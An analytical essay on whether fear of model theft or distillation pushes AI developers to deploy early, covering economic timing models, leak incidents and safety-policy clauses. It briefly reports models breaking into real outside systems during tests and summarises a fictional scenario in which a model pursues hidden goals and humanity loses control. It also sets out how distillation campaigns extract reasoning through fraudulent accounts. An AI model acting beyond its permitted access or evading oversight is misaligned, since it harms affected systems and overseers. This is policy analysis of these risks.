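Political scientists have studied a similar choice in cyber conflict. Someone who knows a secret flaw in an enemy's computers can exploit it now or save it for a more important occasion, but the enemy may find and fix it in the meantime. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) describe such a flaw with two probabilities. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that the flaw will still be usable in the next period if the attacker exploits it now, and *persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it will still be usable if the attacker waits.

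The owner knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake later, so it sets a threshold *T* and uses the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Let *q* be the chance that they do, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a unit of gain in the next period. If the owner uses the weapon, it gets *G* plus *wS* times the weapon's future value. If not, it gets only *wP* times that value. The weapon is therefore worth

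*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

In the paper's main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and using the weapon halves its chance of survival. If persistence is 0.1, the weapon will probably expire anyway, so the owner should use it at once, even for a stake of 1. The owner should wait for a stake of at least 3 if persistence is 0.8, and at least 4 if it is 1.0.

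This is a very clean form of use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but it depends on use making the weapon less likely to survive. If use makes no difference to survival, *P* equals *S* and the last term of the formula disappears. The best policy is then to use the weapon at every opportunity, whatever its persistence, so a greater danger of loss cannot bring the first use any earlier. Most AI systems are closer to this case, since running a system does not use it up. Developers hold back mainly because of the harm accidents could cause, which the cyber formula leaves out.

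Distillation is an exception, because each release gives competitors more outputs to train on. A developer worried about this has a system with high persistence and lower stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev find that the owner of such a system should be patient. With persistence at 0.8, lowering stealth from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the best threshold from 1 to 3.

Axelrod and Iliev tested their reasoning on four episodes. They judge that the Stuxnet worm had low persistence because it relied on four separate secret flaws, and fairly good stealth because it went undetected for 17 months. Both traits favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used it early. The one episode that did not fit their reasoning was China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that power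 for years by not using it. After the halt, Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to wait for higher stakes.

Four cases are weak evidence, especially because the researchers estimated each weapon's persistence and stealth after seeing what its owner did. For example, they explain China's routine cyber espionage by suggesting that the Chinese may have expected either low persistence or high stealth. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers a different model that fits all four episodes and uses fewer hard-to-measure quantities. The cases therefore illustrate the logic better than they prove that governments follow it.

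Persistence can also be hard to estimate. Over three years, people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of known flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so Axelrod and Iliev put the persistence of a weapon built on such flaws close to 1. That estimate is more than a decade old. They expect that as more people search for flaws, persistence will fall and owners will use their weapons sooner.

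### Oil wells and forests under insecure ownership

Economists have more evidence on owners who may lose what they own. According to *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, the conventional view since 1975 has been that a firm at risk of losing a natural resource will use it up too fast. An owner who expects the government to seize a forest next year has a good reason to cut it down now.

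Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, examined this claim for oil and forests. An owner in their model has a probability π of losing everything before the next period and could earn interest at a rate *r* elsewhere. Each unit of next period's value is therefore worth

(1 − π) / (1 + *r*)

today. With a 5% interest rate and a 10% chance of confiscation, this is 0.86, which is what an owner with no fear of confiscation would calculate at an interest rate of nearly 17%. Insecurity works like impatience, just as *h* and *r* add together in the timing model.

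Impatience affects a forest and an oil field differently. Cutting down trees takes little equipment, so an insecure owner will cut more of them and replant less. Oil extraction first requires wells, pumps and pipelines. An insecure owner wants to pump faster from its existing wells, but is reluctant to pay for new ones that someone else may end up owning. In theory, either effect could be stronger.

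Bohn and Deacon built an index of how secure ownership was in each country. They used 3,225 yearly observations of countries to see how national investment varied with the type of government and with events such as revolutions, purges and constitutional changes, then combined these political factors into the index. They compared the index with oil drilling, oil production and changes in forest area.

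More secure countries drilled more oil wells and pumped faster. A difference of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between an average country and a fairly secure one, went with a 46% difference in the number of wells drilled a year and a 25% difference in oil output relative to known reserves. Forests fit the conventional view, with less secure countries losing more. Across 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, the same difference in security went with a 2.32% difference in the change in forest area, about half the average change over the five years. The journal version, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances.

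These comparisons are between countries, which differ in many ways besides the security of property. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or production. They also followed oil production over time within 25 countries and found that security made a significant difference in only seven. In four of these, production rose with security, but Iran, Iraq and Oman pumped faster when ownership became less secure. All three had low and changeable security, and Bohn and Deacon suggest that short-run concerns may have dominated there. The evidence therefore supports both effects but is weaker on their size.

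AI deployment can resemble either resource. Once a developer has trained a system and has chips to run it on, using it for its own research takes little further investment, so fear of loss could hasten that use, just as it hastens the cutting of trees. A large public service may need new data centres and years of income to pay for them, and fear of loss could discourage the developer from building them. The same threat might therefore lead a company to use a system internally at once but delay a wider release.

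## Theft and copying of AI models: the record and how developers responded

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Developers are known to have lost weights they had already shared with outsiders, as well as engineering secrets and source code. Competitors are also known to have collected millions of answers by querying developers' models.

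Someone may still have stolen such weights. A developer may not notice that a file has been copied, or may notice and not disclose it. OpenAI kept one break-in from the public for more than a year.

### Break-ins, insiders and leaks

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker took details of how OpenAI designed its technology but did not reach the computers where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI informed its staff and board that April. It told neither the public nor the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no links to a foreign government. After the break-in, an employee named Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep out Chinese and other foreign spies. Cade Metz of *The New York Times*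 revealed the break-in in July 2024. He described a dispute over security and disclosure, and did not suggest that anyone wanted to release a model sooner.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer happened at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list of stolen secrets includes no trained model. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

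A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September Ding received a prison sentence of one year less a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. Prosecutors proved that Ding took secrets that could help his own start-up, although the case is often described as Chinese state espionage.

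The Next Web, in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. According to the original indictment, Google first became suspicious in December 2023, about nineteen months after the copying began, so the theft could not have affected the company's plans before then. Launching a product earlier would not have helped much once Google knew. A rival with stolen chip designs still has to get the chips made and build a data centre around them, which leaves the victim plenty of time to finish its testing.

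Meta and Mistral, a French developer, have both lost control of model weights, apparently through people with authorised access. Meta offered its first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later an anonymous user posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but told reporters it still believed in approving researchers one by one. In July it published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses. The leak may have made that decision easier by showing how little the approval process protected. But Llama 2 was a new model that nobody had stolen, and Meta had favoured openness before the leak, so this is poor evidence of a company hurrying to use something before losing it.

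After researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, Meta responded by widening access again, this time to the American military and its closest allies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no technical way to enforce this once the weights were public. Meta did extend deployment after an adversary obtained its model, but it was reacting to something that had already happened, and it had given the weights away itself.

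In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a Mistral model to a public website under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He didn't demand its removal, and suggested only that the uploader credit Mistral. Within a month the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, and kept its weights private. Mensch's relaxed reply fits the view that an old model is worth little to a thief, but it is much weaker evidence of how a company would react to losing its newest one.

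In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, and blamed a packaging mistake. The code was for the software around the model, not the model itself. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations, through an outside contractor's systems. The group could use the model but is not known to have copied its weights. The incident still casts some doubt on the idea that a developer can protect a model by restricting it to a few trusted partners, since each partner and contractor is another possible route to the model.

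Between July and September 2026, developers also disclosed that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic traced its cases to a misconfiguration that connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet. Nobody took anything from the developers, so these incidents gave them no reason to use a model before a thief could copy it. If anything, the incidents are a reason to test for longer and under better containment.

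### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and involves no break-in. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who distil somebody else's model without permission.

Drawing on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and on Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a campaign against a closed model goes roughly like this:

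1. **Get access.** Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there buy access from resellers. These run large networks of fraudulent accounts and mix the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it.
2. **Ask about a narrow skill, many times over.** Each request may look innocent by itself. What gives the campaign away is tens of thousands of variations on the same task arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.
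3. **Record the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.** A student learns more from worked solutions than from bare results. DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning that had led there, step by step.
4. **Clean up the material.** The copier discards weak answers and may use another model to score, rewrite or translate the rest.
5. **Train the student.** In the simplest version, the student learns to give the teacher's answer to the same question. The teacher can also set exercises for the student, or grade the student's own attempts so that it learns from the marks.

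Copying doesn't always require much material. Reuters describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model made by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A developer who discovers the copying can stop further collection but can't recover the answers already saved.

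Distillation is a weaker form of copying than stealing a model's weights. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that the copier still needs advanced computing power.

### What American companies and agencies reported in 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been collecting its models' outputs through third-party resellers. On 23 February, Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply), which it attributed to three Chinese companies.

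| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use and coordination of tools |

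DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths. These counts are a poor guide to how much each company gained, because a few thousand difficult, well-chosen problems may improve a student model more than a million routine ones. Even DeepSeek's total is thirty times the number of answers that the Shanghai researchers selected.

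Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, based on internet addresses, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity, and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this because only Anthropic has the full records. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its count could still be right, and a company would normally be reluctant to disclose how many fraudulent customers it had served.

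The White House took up the accusation in a memo dated 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that mainly Chinese groups were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks to get around models' restrictions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memo announced no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had passed a bill that would authorise them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

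On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They argued that distillation was the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

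According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers that remove identifying details, and their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also checked the answers for signs that an American developer had tampered with them.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had come out that January. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download, so a competitor wouldn't need fraudulent accounts to learn from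 it. These problems don't undermine the general finding, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact list of who copied which models.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies did not say the government directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

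### The Chinese defence, and how much copying explains

Chinese officials had already answered the charge in private, at talks in Chengdu in July. American officials complained there about the mass collection of model outputs and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting against actual theft but made no specific commitment. An American official gave this account to Reuters, so the Chinese account may differ.

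The defence is partly right. Distillation is common everywhere, and Reuters reports that it is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but breaking those terms is not the same as stealing a trade secret. The Next Web calls it an open question whether answers that a company sells to the public can count as trade secrets. But calling distillation standard does not excuse using fake accounts to get around a ban on sales to China.

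Sources disagree about how much the copying matters. The official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why this is hard to settle. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Moonshot released the model in July 2026 and claimed it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and accusations of distillation followed immediately. The three agencies later wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. Even if that is true, nobody outside Moonshot can say how good Kimi K3 would have been without that data.

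A developer deciding when to release its next model needs to know whether rivals catch up mainly by copying or through their own engineering. If they mainly copy, withholding the model from them would preserve most of the developer's lead. Otherwise, the developer would lose months of sales and gain very little.

### Hidden reasoning, closed accounts and unchanged release dates

Developers have mostly responded by making their models harder to learn from while continuing to sell them. The earliest measure was to hide the reasoning, as OpenAI did when it introduced o1 in September 2024. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of several reasons. Customers disliked this, especially after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its reasoning fully visible. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, told users that the company would show more,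 but that showing everything would lead to "competitive distillation". Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI began displaying fuller summaries the following month.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects it only imperfectly. Copiers can ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning, and they may also find technical gaps. In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

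To control access, Anthropic built systems to recognise coordinated requests and tightened identity checks for the universities, security researchers and start-ups whose accounts fraudsters most often imitated. It also began working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material without making them worse for ordinary customers. By early April, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing warnings about suspected campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

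In September, the three agencies recommended that developers take the more aggressive step of subtly altering answers when they suspect distillation, so that a copier who doesn't notice would train on bad data. The Next Web objected that honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. The tactic also may not work, because the agencies report that the Chinese companies test for altered answers.

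As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these measures changed a release date. The MiniMax case comes closest to testing whether the threat of copying affects when a developer releases a model. Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Anthropic does not make clear whether it had already noticed the campaign when it released the model. If it had, the prospect of copying did not lead it to delay the release.

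The clearest sign of haste came from OpenAI in January 2025. A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He welcomed the competition and did not mention copying. Within days, OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If so, copying helped speed up OpenAI's releases, but only by producing a stronger competitor. Altman would have had the same reason to hurry if DeepSeek had built R1 entirely by itself, so the episode does not count as use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

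### Why release exposes a model to copying

A competitor can start distilling a model on the day of its release, as MiniMax showed, so a developer worried about distillation has a reason to delay release. That reason is stronger if rivals would take much longer to catch up without access to the model.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that rivals would need eight months to match a company's new model unaided, but only four if they could query it. If the company releases the model immediately, its lead lasts four months. If it uses the model only internally for three months before releasing it, rivals catch up in month seven, so the company gains three months of lead but loses three months of sales. Delaying release beyond month four would not extend the lead further, because rivals would match the model by month eight without querying it.

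Whether delaying a model's release is worthwhile depends on what the company can do with the model in the meantime. An unused chatbot earns nothing, but a model that speeds up the company's own AI research may be worth more if kept for internal use than if released. Delay is less attractive if a competitor is about to release an equally good model, or if the company needs the revenue to pay for chips.

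Keeping a model from the public does not stop an insider like Ding from copying its weights. Fear of weight theft is therefore a reason to begin internal use early, even if fear of distillation is a reason to delay release. A company with both fears might use a new model for its own research almost immediately but keep it from the public for months.

A later release would look like caution to customers and regulators. They might assume that the extra time was going into safety tests, when the company was already using the model to write code and run experiments. Fewer outsiders would also have had the chance to find the model's faults. Releasing it only to selected partners would let some outsiders look for them, but would create some risk of copying.

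There is no public evidence that a developer has yet followed this pattern for fear of being copied. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview fits it, but the company's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. A decision to begin internal use early would be less visible to the public than a changed launch date, so the record of releases cannot rule it out.

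## Short leads, commercial competition and safety promises that depend on being ahead

A developer's lead shrinks even if nobody steals from it, because rivals hire from the same pool of researchers, buy similar chips and keep improving their own models until one catches up. While it is ahead, the leader can win customers who want the best model and can use that model in its own research. This gives it a reason to deploy quickly even without a threat of theft, sabotage or shutdown, so ordinary competition is the main alternative explanation for any rushed deployment.

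### How long the leads are

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He gave these figures to show that delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks was a real sacrifice, an argument that is stronger if leads are short.

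Independent measures also suggest that the American lead is short, although each measures something slightly different. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The index figures are more than a year old, and a gap in scores is hard to convert into time, because a rival might close the last two per cent in a few weeks or need most of a year.

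The gap between American companies can be very short. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Announcement dates can be a poor measure of this gap, however, because either company may have used its model internally for months beforehand.

The gap between American and Chinese developers may also be changing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the passage on leads, suggested that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because American developers had made distillation harder, but offered no measurements.

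### Why a short lead leaves less to steal

Suppose thefts occur at a hazard rate of 0.05 a month and a theft ends a company's lead at once. A company that starts with a three-month lead would keep it for 2.8 months on average, so the threat shortens the lead by about a week. A twelve-month lead would last 9.0 months on average, a loss of three months. With a two-year lead, the expected loss is ten months.

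A month of extra testing uses up a third of a three-month lead, even if there is no risk of theft. If American companies are only a few months apart, competition gives them a much stronger reason to cut testing than theft does. Theft would matter more to a company that was far ahead.

Theft may also matter more to a government than to the company. An American developer's closest competitors are other American developers, and Chinese theft doesn't change its position against them unless the thief sells a competing product in the same markets. But the United States could lose most of a 6-to-12-month national lead. Officials may therefore worry about theft while the company is mainly watching a domestic competitor.

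Abiri argues that haste is pointless when leads are short, since it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. This is a good argument about countries and regulation, but it is weaker for a company, which may be able to turn a few months' head start into commercial benefits that outlast the lead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Early users supply prompts and corrections that improve the model, which attracts more users. A better internal model helps researchers build the next one faster. Customers who have trained an AI agent to know their habits, or built it into their work, find it hard to switch.

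### Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads

A short lead can also weaken promises to be careful. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend partly on its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

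Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page in early December. Its promise to delay applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under these conditions, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

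This promise is harder to bring into force than to end, because it begins only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its competitors but lapses if Anthropic merely stops believing in its lead. Anthropic also doesn't say how many months make a lead "significant", so two American companies three months apart could reasonably disagree about whether the first one's lead qualifies.

Anthropic makes two weaker commitments about competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that its model is safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances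 too, though outsiders can't hold it to that.

It is unclear whether the main promise already applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. A document dated 9 November about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that this model does not meet the threshold. Both can be true because a company can also meet the threshold through the pace of progress across several models. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

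The second condition looks harder to satisfy. If Amodei is right about the length of leads, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is about to build something similar, so its promise to wait might never take effect, even if its security is perfect.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with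 extreme risks.

OpenAI may change the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after an upcoming model, Astra, came close to the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold, and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

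Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It warned that some protections do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Because this condition is about the whole industry, Google DeepMind could invoke it before any competitor had released a dangerous model.

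### What a confirmed theft would change

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, is eight months ahead of everyone else, and is holding the model back until it can show that the risk is contained. It then confirms that a competitor with plenty of chips has copied the weights. Once the competitor runs the copy, Anthropic no longer has a significant lead and its promise to delay lapses. The second commitment, to match careful competitors, probably fails as well, because it requires all competitors to have strong safety arguments and the one with the copied weights may have none.

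The policy would not then force Anthropic to deploy, but the company might argue that using the original adds little danger because the stolen copy already exposes the world to it. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument played a major role in a decision to deploy, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to explicitly approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve one themselves. The report would also have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

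If the thief is instead a criminal gang that cannot run the model at scale, Anthropic still has its lead, so the promise still applies. But its standard for such models includes a strong argument that stolen weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and the theft makes that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic would have to continue or extend its delay. A theft could therefore end a delay or prolong it, depending on who has the weights, and the company might not learn who that is for weeks.

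Under OpenAI's clause, the theft alone would not let the company adjust its requirements. If a competitor only used the stolen model for private research, or a spy agency stored it, OpenAI would have no release to respond to. If the competitor sold the model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements but would have to acknowledge this publicly. For Google DeepMind, a thief who ignored safety would add one more to the developers that already lack similar protections.

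These clauses mostly apply after a theft has produced a closer rival, so they rarely involve use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Anthropic's second condition is a possible exception. If the company believed that spies were about to give its weights to a competitor, it might no longer have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and this could release it from a promise to wait. That would be true only if a stolen copy counts as a model the competitor has "developed", which the wording leaves open.

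### The theft in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known account of what might follow such a theft. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses its own models to automate AI research. In early 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of one of these models, Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released to the public. The American government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project. OpenBrain continues to build more capable successors.

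Later that year, researchers find evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is pursuing goals of its own. The Chinese project is only a couple of months behind when the company's overseers must decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending they keep using it and humanity loses control, and in the other they slow down. Abiri cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights can erase a lead that a developer might have used to work on safety.

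In AI 2027, the prospect of theft by spies does not lead OpenBrain to rush Agent-2 into use. The theft helps China, which makes a later pause look riskier, and losing a lead would weaken Anthropic's promise in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose when the theft happens and how much it helps China, so the scenario is not evidence of how likely either is. In its two endings, people with a very short lead make different choices, which usefully counters the idea that a close race leaves no choice.

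### Using a lead to help defenders

Some uses of a lead are most valuable at the beginning. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and dozens of other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public because its ability to find flaws would also help attackers.

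This arrangement puts pressure on a developer to deploy quickly. If defenders repair a flaw in April, an attacker who gets a similar model in June cannot use it, but defenders who also get access in June have no head start. Axios reported that leading AI companies wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly. A company that expected thieves to take its model would have a stronger reason to start early, and that added pressure would pass the test.

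Anthropic would have faced a deadline even without the threat of theft. OpenAI matched its model within about a month, and Axios described Chinese developers as racing to catch up. Project Glasswing is therefore better evidence that a short-lived lead can hasten a limited deployment than that fear of theft can. It also shows that early deployment need not be wide, since Anthropic gave some people the model early by withholding it from everyone else.

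The approach has weaknesses. After a flaw is found, somebody must still write a repair and users must install it. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves users who are slow to install it more exposed for a while. Big companies with security teams benefit first, while a small hospital or a foreign utility outside the programme depends on its suppliers. Adding partners would spread the benefit but make a leak more likely.

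### Shortened tests and voluntary delays

The clearest reports of hurried testing concern OpenAI. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers were getting days with new models instead of months. People familiar with the work attributed the change to pressure to release quickly and stay competitive, and did not cite theft. OpenAI's new framework also relied on automated tests supplemented by deeper reviews, so some of the shortening may reflect faster methods, though automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

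In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treated Anthropic's revised promise as an example of competition weakening safety. It also described how quickly a rival can replace a company that refuses a customer's request. Anthropic would not allow the American military to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

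In that episode, Anthropic was hurt by refusing a customer, which is different from cutting a test short. The harm was also smaller than it first appeared, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Tegmark told Axios that the companies were to blame for the race because they had spent years stalling broad regulation. He thought turning their voluntary commitments into law might have kept the race from escalating.

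Developers with short leads have also slowed down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November so that its protections could keep up. In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that would guide the pace of its work. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses about an extra 20% of computing power. Both companies took these steps while competitors were close behind and foreign developers were copying their models' outputs.

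A pause in releases may not extend to internal use, but it weighs against the idea that a lead of a few months forces everyone to launch as soon as possible. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. He concedes that although the leader has more power to improve competitors' practices, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

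Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) blamed commercial incentives for encouraging a race to the bottom and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. A shared limit would let each company test for longer without falling behind the others, but it would not keep out spies. If most of the haste comes from competition, such an agreement would help a great deal, though some forms would need government support because competitors face legal obstacles to coordinating.

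### How competition can cause either haste or delay

Choi and colleagues modeled the problem as two companies competing over two periods. Each company has an AI product that may be unsafe. If a company deploys in the first period, everyone learns whether its product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if not. If the company waits, it can run tests that give imperfect information about safety. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the later market. The two products are likely to share faults because developers use similar methods. Each company pays for only part of the harm it causes.

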